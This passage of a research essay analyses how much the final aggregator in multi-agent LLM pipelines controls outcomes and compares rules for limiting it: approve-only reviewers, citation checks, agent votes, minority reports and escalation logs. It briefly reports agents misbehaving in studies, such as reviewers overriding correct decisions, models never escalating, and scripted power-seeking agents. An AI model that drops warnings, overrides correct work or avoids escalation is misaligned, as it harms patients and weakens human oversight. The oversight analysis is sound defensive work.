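Here *n* is the number of agents, *v*(*S*) is the success rate of a team *S*, and the sum covers every team that doesn't include agent *i*. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of *S* join before *i*.

Suppose a pipeline has three workers and an aggregator, and it succeeds only with the aggregator and at least two workers. If the agents join one at a time, the aggregator turns failure into success when it joins third or fourth. That happens in half of all possible orders, so its share is 1/2, and the workers get 1/6 each. If the aggregator needs only one worker, it turns failure into success unless it joins first, so its share is 3/4 and each worker gets 1/12. If the result is a plain majority vote of the workers, any two of them are enough and the aggregator's share is 0.

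| What success requires | Shapley value: aggregator, each worker | Leave-one-out: aggregator, each worker |
|---|---|---|
| The aggregator and two workers | 1/2, 1/6 | 1, 0 |
| The aggregator and one worker | 3/4, 1/12 | 1, 0 |
| Two workers (majority vote) | 0, 1/3 | 0, 0 |

In the last row, leave-one-out gives nobody any credit, because the team can do without any single member. The Shapley value avoids this problem, but it raises the aggregator's share from 1/2 to 3/4 just because the workers become easier to replace, even though the aggregator does nothing differently. With ten workers, any one of whom is enough, the aggregator's share would be 10/11.

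Neither score depends on how much freedom the aggregator has to choose its output. If the county's pipeline fails without the aggregator, the aggregator gets the same share whether it can write any figure or only copy the middle one into a form.

### Removing an agent or replacing its model

*Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of intervening on an agent: removing it, replacing its model (GPT-5.4) with GPT-OSS-120B, rewriting its prompt with an automatic optimizer, and asking another model to predict what would happen without it. The agent's score is the resulting change in the success rate, so a negative score means the rate fell.

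They used four benchmarks. PlanCraft requires agents to craft items in a world based on the game Minecraft, and WorkBench consists of office tasks such as scheduling meetings and sending emails. BrowseComp-Plus poses hard research questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and LiveCodeBench consists of competitive programming problems. Each team had four or five workers with different roles, arranged in one of four structures:

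| Structure | How the agents communicate |
|---|---|
| Independent | Each worker attempts the whole task alone |
| Decentralized | Workers share their findings with each other between rounds |
| Centralized | An orchestrator assigns subtasks, reads the findings and writes the final answer |
| Hybrid | As in the centralized structure, but workers also share findings directly |

To measure how evenly the credit was spread, Lu and colleagues calculated each agent's share by dividing the absolute value of its score by the sum of those values. They then calculated the entropy of the shares, as Bilgin and colleagues did for the support each answer had in a debate, and divided the entropy by its maximum. The result is 0 if one agent has all the credit and 1 if all agents have equal shares. In the example with three workers, one share of 1/2 and three of 1/6 give 0.90, while one share of 3/4 and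 three of 1/12 give 0.60.

On PlanCraft with a centralized team, the entropy of the Shapley values was 0.580 when the researchers removed agents and 0.929 when they replaced the agents' models. A team of six would have an entropy of about 0.58 if one agent had 72% of the credit and the others shared the rest equally, and about 0.93 if the top agent had 38%.

Removing the orchestrator leaves no agent to assign the subtasks or write the answer, while replacing its model gives that work to another model. If success depended heavily on which model did this work, credit measured by replacement should also be concentrated on the orchestrator. A large loss from removal and a small one from replacement therefore suggest that the team needs an orchestrator but depends little on which model fills the role.

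The entropy figures alone are weak evidence for this. They don't identify the agent with the most credit, and they ignore how large the effects are, so six tiny random effects can look like evenly shared influence. The result also depends on the scoring method. These are the entropies for all four benchmarks with a centralized team:

| Benchmark | Shapley: removal, replacement | Leave-one-out: removal, replacement |
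|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 0.580, 0.929 | 0.534, 0.387 |
| WorkBench | 0.739, 0.933 | 0.794, 0.678 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.629, 0.827 | 0.518, 0.984 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.481, 0.754 | 0.524, 0.815 |

The gap reverses on PlanCraft and WorkBench under leave-one-out. Lu and colleagues describe the pattern as broadly similar under both methods, which is true of their hybrid teams but not of these teams.

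The orchestrator's own Shapley values are more convincing. Removing the orchestrator lowered success by 16 to 34 percentage points in every centralized and hybrid team. Replacing its model generally changed success by between −4 and +3 points.

On LiveCodeBench, the Coder was the only agent that could write to the shared solution, and removing it lowered success by 62 to 64 points in the teams without an orchestrator. Replacing its model also lowered success in all four structures. The Coder isn't the last agent in the pipeline, so a high removal score isn't specific to last agents. Any agent with a tool that the others lack can have one.

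The replacement scores depend on the substitute model, and GPT-OSS-120B is a fairly capable one. When the researchers used weaker substitutes in other teams, success held up longer if the orchestrator kept its original model. They also measured average success, which can hide a lot of influence. For example, a new orchestrator that improves ten answers out of 100 and worsens ten others scores zero, although it decided 20 outcomes.

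How much the last agent appears to matter also depends on what is measured. Lu and colleagues tested a medical system in which a safety reviewer checks and refines the final recommendation. Replacing the reviewer's model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 1 point and the score on medical ethics questions by 8 points. A developer who measured only diagnostic accuracy would conclude that the reviewer had little effect.

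### Asking a model to predict the removal

Testing every possible team is expensive. One full set of removals on PlanCraft, covering all four structures, cost about $705, compared with $27 for asking GPT-5-mini to predict the results. Leave-one-out cost less than the full set, at $213, because a team of six needs seven tests instead of 64. It usually ranked the agents much as the Shapley value did, but the two agreed poorly on WorkBench, where two workers had identical roles and the team could lose either one without much harm.

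The predictions were poor. On PlanCraft they were wrong in 30–52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success for a reduced team that failed. The table compares predicted and real success rates for all possible centralized teams on PlanCraft. An *R*² of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative number is worse. The rank correlation measures only whether the predictions put the teams in the right order.

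| Model making the prediction | *R*² | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −11.93 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −21.46 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5-mini | −15.61 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | −39.48 | 0.67 |

The models could partly predict which teams would do better, but they badly overestimated how well the teams would do. GPT-5.4 was the worst on both measures, although it also ran the team. Giving GPT-5-mini a detailed rubric, letting it revise its predictions, or taking a majority of three predictions made the *R*² even worse.

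The models' predictions worked well in one setting, LiveCodeBench with independent workers. *R*² was between 0.79 and 0.96 there because any team without the Coder scored zero, and the models could mostly infer this from the roles. On BrowseComp-Plus with independent workers, the models ranked the teams in nearly reverse order. They also tended to overestimate the effect of removing an orchestrator. A developer who asks a model which agent matters most may therefore get an answer based on the agents' roles and their place in the hierarchy.

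### Most failures are the orchestrator's, but it may also catch errors

Another approach is to examine failed tasks and identify which agent caused each failure. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this by hand for four systems that used GPT-4o as the orchestrator. They attributed errors in planning or assigning work to the orchestrator and errors in using tools to the other agents.

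On average, they traced 67.7% of failures to the orchestrator. Its share was highest, at 79.0%, in a system that retrieved and combined information from news and a knowledge graph. There the orchestrator often failed to reconcile conflicting reports, which is an aggregator's job, but it also chose poor search strategies. Its share was lowest, at 63.8%, in a web browsing system. If the overall figure is a plain average of the four systems, the orchestrator's share in the other two, for research reports and coding, must have been about 64% each, so only the retrieval system had a much higher share than the rest.

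These shares measure failures, not influence, and an agent that makes most of the decisions will probably make most of the mistakes. Zhu and colleagues also point out that an orchestrator sometimes notices another agent's failure and rearranges the work. If the orchestrator then loses track of the task, the failure counts as its own, and the two categories can't also record the other agent's error that started the problem.

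In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers tried many different models as the orchestrator on 679 tasks, with seven other agents running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Success ranged from 7.4% with DeepSeek-R1 to 44.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. That gap is far larger than the few points Lu and colleagues found, probably in part because they tried only one substitute, a good one, in their main tests. But each orchestrator also chose which agents to call and what to ask them, so the gap includes its influence on the earlier work as well as its handling of the results.

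Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that errors spread least in teams with an orchestrator, which seems at first to contradict the failure analysis. They ran 260 combinations of model, benchmark and structure, with the same tools and similar computing budgets. Lu and colleagues later borrowed their four team structures, though Kim and colleagues' independent teams joined the workers' outputs without comparing them.

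| Structure | Error amplification, estimated from execution logs |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 |
| Centralized | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 |
| Independent | 17.2 |

The 17.2 is an estimate of how much extra computation came from failures of coordination. It does not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. Independent teams, for example, succeeded on 37.0% of tasks and single agents on 46.6%, so their error rates were 63.0% and 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, error amplification did not significantly predict success (*p* = 0.66).

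The two studies are compatible, because an orchestrator can catch many of the workers' errors and still cause most of the remaining failures. But Kim and colleagues give only modest support for the idea that a central coordinator keeps errors out of the final answer. The coordinator's effect also varied greatly by task. Centralized teams succeeded 63.1% of the time on financial analysis, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, but 28.2% of the time on PlanCraft, compared with 56.8% for a single agent.

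On PlanCraft, Lu and colleagues' centralized team did worse without its orchestrator, but in Kim and colleagues' tests a single agent did twice as well as the whole centralized team. The two studies used different models, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, an agent can have a high removal score in a team that does worse than a single agent working alone.

### Changing only the last agent

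A developer can measure how much the last agent in a pipeline decides by saving the earlier agents' outputs, giving them to two different last agents, and counting how many final answers change and in which direction. Political scientists have to estimate conferees' influence indirectly, because nobody can rerun a conference with the same two bills and different conferees.

Some answers would change anyway, because language models often give different answers to the same input. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) reran a system that ranks possible rare diseases for a patient, each time removing one agent that came after the ranking and couldn't affect it. The share of the 624 patients whose correct disease came first still moved by up to 2.4 percentage points. Someone who didn't know that these agents came after the ranking might have concluded that the agent that writes the explanation was harming the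 diagnosis.

Suppose a developer has saved the reports on 200 questions from county officials. Running the same last model twice changes 12 answers, and switching to a different model changes 50. The choice of last model therefore determines the answer to roughly 38 questions, or about one in five.

To find the direction of the changes, the developer also asks the new model each question without the reports. If 40 of the 50 changed answers moved towards the answers it gave alone and 10 moved away, that suggests the new model is pulling the final answers towards its own. But it may simply be right more often, so the developer should look separately at the questions it gets wrong alone. If the final answers move towards its answers there too, it is pulling the pipeline towards its own errors.

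Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) ran the first half of this test in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* In their system, three agents answer a medical question, three more revise the answers, and an aggregator writes the final one. The researchers saved the first six agents' outputs, changed only the aggregator's model, and measured how often the reasoning in the final answer contained false or unsupported claims.

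The table shows the average share of claims that a medical reference contradicted, on 200 exam questions. The last row comes from the main experiment, which used slightly different settings.

| Earlier agents | Aggregator | Contradicted claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-5.4-mini | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Llama 3.2 3B | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% |

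Replacing a weak aggregator with a strong one removed about 70% of the contradicted claims and lowered the error rate in 11 of 12 comparisons across all measures and tasks. Increasing the number of earlier agents from three to seven never changed an error rate by more than 1.5 percentage points.

Jang and colleagues conclude that the aggregator alone isn't decisive, since a weak aggregator did well with good drafts. They mean that the result also depends on what the earlier agents write. When the drafts were weak, though, changing only the aggregator clearly changed the result, so it was decisive in that narrower sense.

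It's less clear whether the strong aggregator corrected the weak drafts or mostly ignored them. It could also read the medical case and the answer options, and its 4.4% is almost the same as the 4.2% it got when it answered alone. In the bridge example, a last model that sees only the three reports couldn't start again from the evidence.

The researchers compared average error rates but did not measure how many answers changed or whether they moved towards the aggregator's own answers. The error rates are also somewhat uncertain, because another model labeled the claims. When two of the researchers labeled a sample of 150 claims from the exam questions, they agreed with each other on only 64%.

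Other studies have run parts of the test. *LightRouter* (2025) tried several open models as the aggregator and found that the choice significantly affected the quality of the result, as Wang and colleagues had found with Mixture-of-Agents. Ji and colleagues kept the candidate answers fixed and measured how accuracy changed with the selection rule.

*Do More Agents Help?* (2026) counts answer changes in each direction but does not hold inputs fixed. It compares the first and final answers to 371 school mathematics problems in a system where agents with different roles discuss each problem. Thirty-six answers changed from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. In one case, the first answer and the last recorded answer in the discussion were both 12, which was correct, but the system returned 10, so the error must have come from the last step. Most of the other changes could have come from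 any point in the discussion. Also, if most first answers were right, many more answers could get worse than could improve.

There is direct evidence that changing only the last agent can change the outcome, but none of these studies measures how far the last agent moves answers towards its own views.

Even a complete version of the test would miss some of the last agent's power. It leaves out the effect of an orchestrator's choice of tasks, because the reports already exist when the test begins. It also leaves out how the earlier agents changed what they wrote because they expected a certain judge. In Shepsle and Weingast's example, the floor votes for the committee's bill because the committee could veto the amendment. If the committee were replaced after that vote with one that approves everything, the outcome would be the same, so the committee's measured influence would be zero.

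## Rules that limit the last stage

Suppose a hospital uses a pipeline to review treatment plans, and a doctor wants to treat a urinary infection with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. One agent checks the diagnosis, another checks the treatment guideline, and both approve the plan. A third reads the medication list, sees that the patient takes the blood thinner warfarin, and warns that the antibiotic can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause serious bleeding. The last model combines the three reports into a short review for the doctor and leaves out the warning.

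Six kinds of rule could limit the last model's power here. Most of them can also stop it from correcting the other agents' mistakes.

### A reviewer that can only approve or reject

One rule allows the last model only to release or reject a review drafted by an earlier agent. A rejection triggers a safe default, such as holding the treatment until a pharmacist has checked the plan. The hold is safe only if the pharmacist comes soon, because an untreated infection can get worse during the wait. As with a committee's veto, the last model's power depends on how good the default is.

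Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested a reviewer like this on AI agents that did customer service for a simulated shop. When an agent finished a task, its own model read up to eight of the most recent messages and accepted or rejected the result. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%), for less than a cent per task. The share of tasks that ended with an accepted wrong result fell from about 57% to 21%.

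That is a good return for a cent, but by these counts about four in ten accepted results were still wrong. When Zhang and colleagues calculate the reviewer's value, they also count a correct result as a success even if the reviewer rejected it, which leaves out the main drawback of a strict reviewer. The reviewer stopped about five wrong results for each correct one it withheld, so it is worth having unless withholding a correct result does more than five times as much harm as releasing a wrong one.

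When a chamber rejects a conference report, existing law stays in force. Rejection in an AI pipeline keeps things as they were only if the reviewer acts before the agents do anything irreversible. If an agent has already paid a refund, for example, a later rejection doesn't recover the money.

A reviewer can also be too lenient. In *AstroReview* (2025), a system that reviews proposals for telescope time, the fullest set of review steps judged only 46% of weak proposals correctly. (The weak proposals were synthetic, and some still had features that appealed to reviewers.)

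A reviewer that can only reject decisions can't supply the right answer, even when it knows what that is. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, measured what a developer gains and loses by restricting a reviewer's power to replace decisions. An agent chose one of seven policies for seven imaginary people with different ideal points. It was supposed to choose the best policy for the whole group from those within a set distance of one protected person's ideal point. A reviewer with the same information then recommended a policy.

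Ali applied two rules to the same recommendations. Under "broad override", the recommendation always took effect. Under an "evidence gate", it took effect only if a program confirmed that the original choice broke the protected limit and that the replacement didn't.

With broad override, each of the two models Ali tested replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with worse ones. The gate prevented this by design, and it blocked none of the reviewers' fully correct repairs. But it did much more harm on a second set of tasks, where the agent chose public projects within a budget. The reviewers often improved choices that broke no rule but weren't the best, and the gate blocked those improvements.

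Whether the gate is worth having therefore depends on how often the first agent is already right. For the model Qwen3-8B on the budget tasks, the gate gained 59.4 percentage points when the original choice was the best one and lost 51.0 points when it was allowed but not the best. If no choice breaks a rule and a share *p* are already the best, the gate wins when

59.4*p* > 51.0(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above about 46%. For the other model, Mistral Small, *p* has to be above about 68%. Both models are small, and a stronger reviewer would probably spoil fewer correct choices.

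### Limits on what the last step may write

A scope rule like the one for conferees would limit the last model to what the reports contain and require it to link each claim to a source.

*LabourCrew* (2026) describes a system for opinions on labor law in which a program checks that each cited passage exists and contains the quoted words exactly, apart from spacing. The program removes any claim that fails. This check shows that a quotation is real, but not that it supports the claim.

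The system also has a gate that decides which claims to release. The gate can use a threshold only if

*n*/(*n* + 1) · *R* + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*,

where *n* is the number of test claims, *R* is the rate at which the threshold wrongly accepts them, and *α* is the error rate that the developer will tolerate. If *α* is 5% and *n* is 99, *R* can be at most about 4%. With fewer than 19 test claims, no threshold can pass, and the gate rejects everything. The guarantee covers the average error rate, and only if new claims resemble the test claims.

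Neither check would help the patient on warfarin. The last model can trace "the antibiotic follows the guideline" to the guideline agent's report, but the problem is a sentence missing from the review. To catch an omission, a program has to check that each warning in the reports appears in the final text. This is easy if the agents put warnings in a separate labeled field, but hard if they mention them in the middle of a paragraph.

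A stricter version uses a fixed rule to do the merging. In ORCH, which Zhou and Chan (2026) call deterministic, the procedure is fixed but a model still does the merging. Three models each analyze part of a question, and a fourth call to a model reads the analyses and gives the final answer, which can be one that none of the three chose. The study compares ORCH with a system that does use a fixed rule, a majority vote of the same three models.

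| Test | ORCH | Majority vote | Seconds per question: ORCH, vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 81.3% | 74.0% | 11.8, 3.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 73.3% | 50.7% | 18.3, 3.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 39.7% | 11.5, 3.0 |

ORCH also cost about three times as much as the vote. Some of the accuracy gap in the table, and probably most of it in mathematics, comes from ORCH's extra reasoning rather than the vote's fixed rule. ORCH's models wrote out an analysis before answering, while the voters returned only an answer. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 27.7% on school mathematics, far below what it can do when it writes out its steps.

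A fixed rule also gives power to whoever writes it. For example, a majority vote would drop the warfarin warning by two to one, while a rule that copies every medication warning into the review would keep it, along with any false ones.

### Approval by the earlier agents

A developer could require the earlier agents to approve the final text, just as both chambers must approve a conference report. The system in *WSI-Agents* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which analyzes microscope slides of tissue, comes close to this. A summarizing agent takes the highest-scoring of several models' answers, adds consistent material from the others, and writes a summary. "Reasoning agents" then suggest changes, and the summarizing agent revises the summary until more than half of those agents endorse it.

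But the reasoning agents belong to the summary stage and did none of the earlier work. By the time they vote, the summarizing agent has already picked a best answer and selected material that agrees with it. Removing the reasoning agents lowered the system's average score from 0.637 to 0.561, but this doesn't show that the vote helped, because it also removed their suggestions.

Majority approval wouldn't protect the patient either. The diagnosis and guideline agents would find their own points in the review and could approve it by two votes to one. If approval had to be unanimous, the medication agent could block the text until it included the warning, but any agent with a mistaken objection could also block a good review. Either rule adds at least one call per agent for each draft. As with conferees, a yes-or-no vote would still leave the writer a range of texts to choose from.

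Votes are also worth less if the voters tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of *k* voters have an average correlation of *ρ*, together they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent voters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences were related. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. More models with the same correlation could never bring the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if their errors had been independent.

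Approval by copies of one model adds even less. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only in their random training seed, and an average of 0.24 between different models. At those values, three near-copies are equivalent to about 1.7 independent voters, and three different models to about 2.0. Reid and colleagues call the broader problem "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. An error that all the evaluators share doesn't show up in their scores, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes, so more voting won't reveal it.

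The hospital's agents read different documents, so their approval should be stronger evidence than these figures suggest. A unanimous vote by three copies of one model that all read the same draft is much weaker evidence than it looks.

### Competing drafts and minority reports

A pipeline can also give the reader more than one text. Two models can write separate final drafts, or a program can attach the dissenting agent's report to the main answer. In Ryan's model of state legislatures, a competing report helps the median voter most when the two proposers are on opposite sides of her. Two drafts from the same model are more likely to leave out the same warning than drafts from two different models.

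*Minority Sentinel* (2026) gives an idea of how often a dissenting report would be right. On six tests, the agents split 2–1 on 39.1% of questions, and the minority was right in 25.5% of those splits. For every 100 questions, a reader would therefore get about 39 minority reports, of which about 10 would be right, but it is hard to tell which ones. When a model judged whether to overturn the majority, accuracy fell by 1.37 percentage points. A small classifier trained on features of the debates raised accuracy by 1.71 points, far below the roughly 10 points possible if the majority were overturned only when the minority was right.

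Checking the evidence at the point where the agents' reasoning diverges may work better. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested this on questions where the majority was wrong and a minority was right. On one set of mathematics problems, the method recovered 81.82% of the right answers, compared with 72.73% for an ordinary model judge. Those percentages match 9 and 8 out of 11, so the difference could be a single question.

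In medicine, the problem may be less common. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) found that a wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority view in 2.6% to 6.4% of audits, depending on the dataset.

The program should attach the dissent in the dissenting agent's own words. If the last model summarizes it, the warning may get weaker. Zhu and colleagues found that summaries represent minority opinions less well than others. The main drawback is the time doctors spend reading dissents. If 39 of every 100 reviews include one and most of the dissents are wrong, doctors may stop reading them.

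### Changing who combines the reports

A developer can keep the last step's powers unchanged but give them to a different model, a panel, or several models in turn. A different model at least won't have written any of the reports, so it won't favor its own. But changing how the last step is assigned doesn't guarantee a different outcome. In state legislatures, giving the minority party a say in choosing conferees seems to have shifted delegations' positions very little relative to their chambers.

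Panels of models have shown little or no gain over their best member. On Kohli's three main tests, the nine models together scored 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7%, while the best single model on each test scored 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that, on seven sets of ratings, no jury that returned its members' median score was significantly more accurate than its best member.

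A developer often doesn't know in advance which model is best, so a panel can still be a sensible way to avoid choosing a bad one. But every member has to be called, and a panel works much better for choosing an answer than for writing one. If each member writes its own review for the doctor, something still has to combine the reviews.

Neither study tested rotation, but it seems more likely to spread errors than to remove them. Suppose one of three models always omits medication warnings. If the hospital always uses that model, all its patients are at risk, and if it rotates among the three, a third of them are. Choosing one of the three at random and keeping it would carry the same average risk. Rotation lets the hospital compare the models and notice that one passes on fewer warnings. It could also make it harder for the earlier agents to learn to tailor their output to a particular judge.

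### Sending the plan back

Only the first chamber to vote on a conference report can send it back to the conferees, but a pipeline can keep this option open for longer. The last model could send the plan back to an agent and ask it a question, or an agent that objects to the final text could reopen it. The pipeline would log each objection for a human overseer.

Models may not escalate decisions even when given the option. When Ali let reviewers keep, replace or escalate a decision, neither Qwen nor Mistral escalated once in 288 reviews. Having the choice did change how they behaved. Qwen kept all 48 correct decisions but also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the protected limit, while Mistral replaced all 48 correct decisions with worse ones. A program can avoid relying on the model's judgment by returning the plan whenever a medication warning is missing from the review.

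Each return takes time, so the pipeline needs a limit on the number of rounds and a default for when it reaches that limit. Another round can also lead the agent that was right to change its answer, since expert agents in AI teams sometimes compromise with those that know less. If the medication agent softens its warning the second time, the log should still contain the original, but that helps this patient only if someone reads the log before treatment starts.

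### Comparing the rules on the medical plan

In the example so far, the last model makes the mistake. Suppose instead that the medication agent misses the warfarin and the last model, which can also read the patient's record, finds it. The table compares the rules in both cases.

| Rule | An agent reports the danger and the last model would leave it out | Only the last model notices the danger | Main cost |
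|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | The warning is lost | The last model adds the warning | Nothing extra |
| Approve or reject only | The warning survives if the draft contains it | The last model can hold the plan but can't add the warning | Delayed treatment |
| A source for every claim | The warning can still be lost | The rule blocks the warning unless the patient's record counts as a source | Checking the sources |
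| A fixed rule that copies all medication warnings | The doctor sees the warning | There is no warning to copy | False alarms |
| Majority approval by the earlier agents | The warning can still lose by 2–1 | The warning needs two agents' approval | A call to each agent for every draft |
| Minority report attached | The doctor sees the warning | The last model adds the warning | More for the doctor to read |
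| A different model or a panel | The result depends on the new model or panel | The result depends on the new model or panel | More calls, for a panel |
| Return to an earlier stage, with a log | The medication agent can object, and the log keeps the warning | The last model can ask the medication agent to check again | Extra rounds and an overseer's time |

For drug interactions, a hospital could sensibly combine these rules by copying every medication warning into the review, letting the last model add warnings but not remove them, and holding the plan if a warning is serious. The last model could then make the review more cautious but not less. This would work badly where caution can also harm patients, such as in deciding who gets the last intensive-care beds.

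### Does a team need a strong coordinator?

The six rules address the risk that one agent has too much power, but a team can also fail because no agent takes responsibility for the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model.

One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, a share called the safety score, and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both. The test had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so the software had to treat at least 27 patients to reach 95%. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so treating 27 patients and discharging the other 73 would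 cost $1,445 per patient on average.

In the other task, the software recommended news articles, and the most popular ones were mostly misinformation. The safety score was the share of recommendations that weren't misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points each setup gained over the ordinary team, averaged over five Claude models with a regression.

| Setup | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
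| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both the lead and the document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was a coder whom the manager made responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. Using both the safety lead and the safety document was the most reliable setup. The safety lead's gain on news and the group chat's gain on sepsis could both be due to chance.

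Mutual critique did not reliably help. The researchers tried having separate reviewers, fellow coders or the manager review the work, and each reviewer could approve it or ask for changes. Telling reviewers to look for safety problems did not reliably close the gap, and neither did requiring coders to report safety problems to the manager. These results give further reason to doubt rules that rely on agents to send work back.

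On the sepsis task, ordinary teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it. Those behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents, but only 16% of the gap on the news task.

These results support giving one agent responsibility for the whole result and the power to change it. They provide less support for a strong coordinator, because the ordinary team already had a manager who divided up the work. The manager couldn't edit the code, while the safety lead could test the software, see which patients it missed and fix the problem. Ali's reviewers also had broad power, but they had no more information than the agents they overruled. This difference in information may explain why broad power helped in one study and did harm in the other.

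The safety score also rewards caution, since software that treats every patient gets a perfect score, at a cost of $4,000 per patient. With both the lead and the document, teams scored higher on sepsis than single agents. They seem to have been pulled in the direction the researchers wanted. A lead told to protect the budget might have moved the result the other way.

### Separation of powers in AgentCity

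*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a way to govern agents that belong to different owners, modeled on the separation of powers in constitutional government. Agents make rules by voting, software carries them out, and humans settle disputes and can penalize the owners of agents that misbehave. The rules are written as smart contracts, which are programs on a public blockchain. The April 2026 version includes a plan for experiments but no results.

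After the agents approve a proposal, an agent called the Codifier produces the final text by filling in a contract template. A program then compares each value in the contract with the approved proposal and rejects the contract if any differ. The Codifier, like the model that copies the middle bridge estimate into a form, is therefore indispensable but never decisive if the check works.

This strongly limits the last step, and it suits budgets and deadlines. It would be much harder to use for the hospital's review, because a program can't compare free text with an approved proposal value by value.

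Power can also move to earlier steps. In AgentCity, one agent coordinates the debate and another supplies evidence before it begins, so both could influence what the voters approve. The proposal includes some protections, such as keeping minority votes on the ballot and a rotation rule that prevents any human judge from being the sole approver of more than two decisions of the same type in a row. But Ruan and Zhang assume that the agents running the process are trustworthy, and leave the case where one isn't for later work.

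### Where the comparison with legislatures breaks down

Shepsle and Weingast's model works because members have stable preferences that others can predict. An AI agent's preferences may depend heavily on its prompt. In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) simulated a small legislature of AI agents, but they had to write the agents' fears, beliefs and hidden agendas into the prompts.

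In that simulation, a charter of principles halved an index of power-seeking language, from 1.85 to 0.92. With a mediator that also wrote compromises, the index fell to 0.45. This is weak evidence that institutions can restrain AI agents, because the researchers ran few simulations and the index measures only certain kinds of language. It also doesn't support giving the last stage little power, since the index was lowest when an agent wrote the compromise.

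An agent's vote may do little to limit the last stage if the agent's preferences aren't stable. Suppose the guideline agent approves a review when the prompt mentions the benefits first and rejects it when the prompt mentions the risks first. Whoever chooses the order then controls the vote. A developer can check for this by asking for the same vote several times with different wording.

Operators can also replace an aggregator at will. A hospital can run two models on the same saved reports and switch to the better one the same day, whereas a legislative chamber that dislikes its conferees has to go through the Speaker or find another procedure. Rules about who combines the reports therefore matter less in AI deliberation than in a legislature.

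It also makes every other rule easier to remove. If minority reports slow down the hospital's work, an administrator can turn them off without asking the agents, and the doctors may not notice.

Reid and colleagues assume that one organization controls how all the agents are set up. In that setting, a vote by the agents is only a way to find errors, and the hospital has no reason to keep it if it doesn't improve the reviews. The comparison with legislatures fits better when agents represent owners with conflicting interests, as in AgentCity. Those owners have their own reasons to want a vote on the final text, and no single operator can simply take it away.
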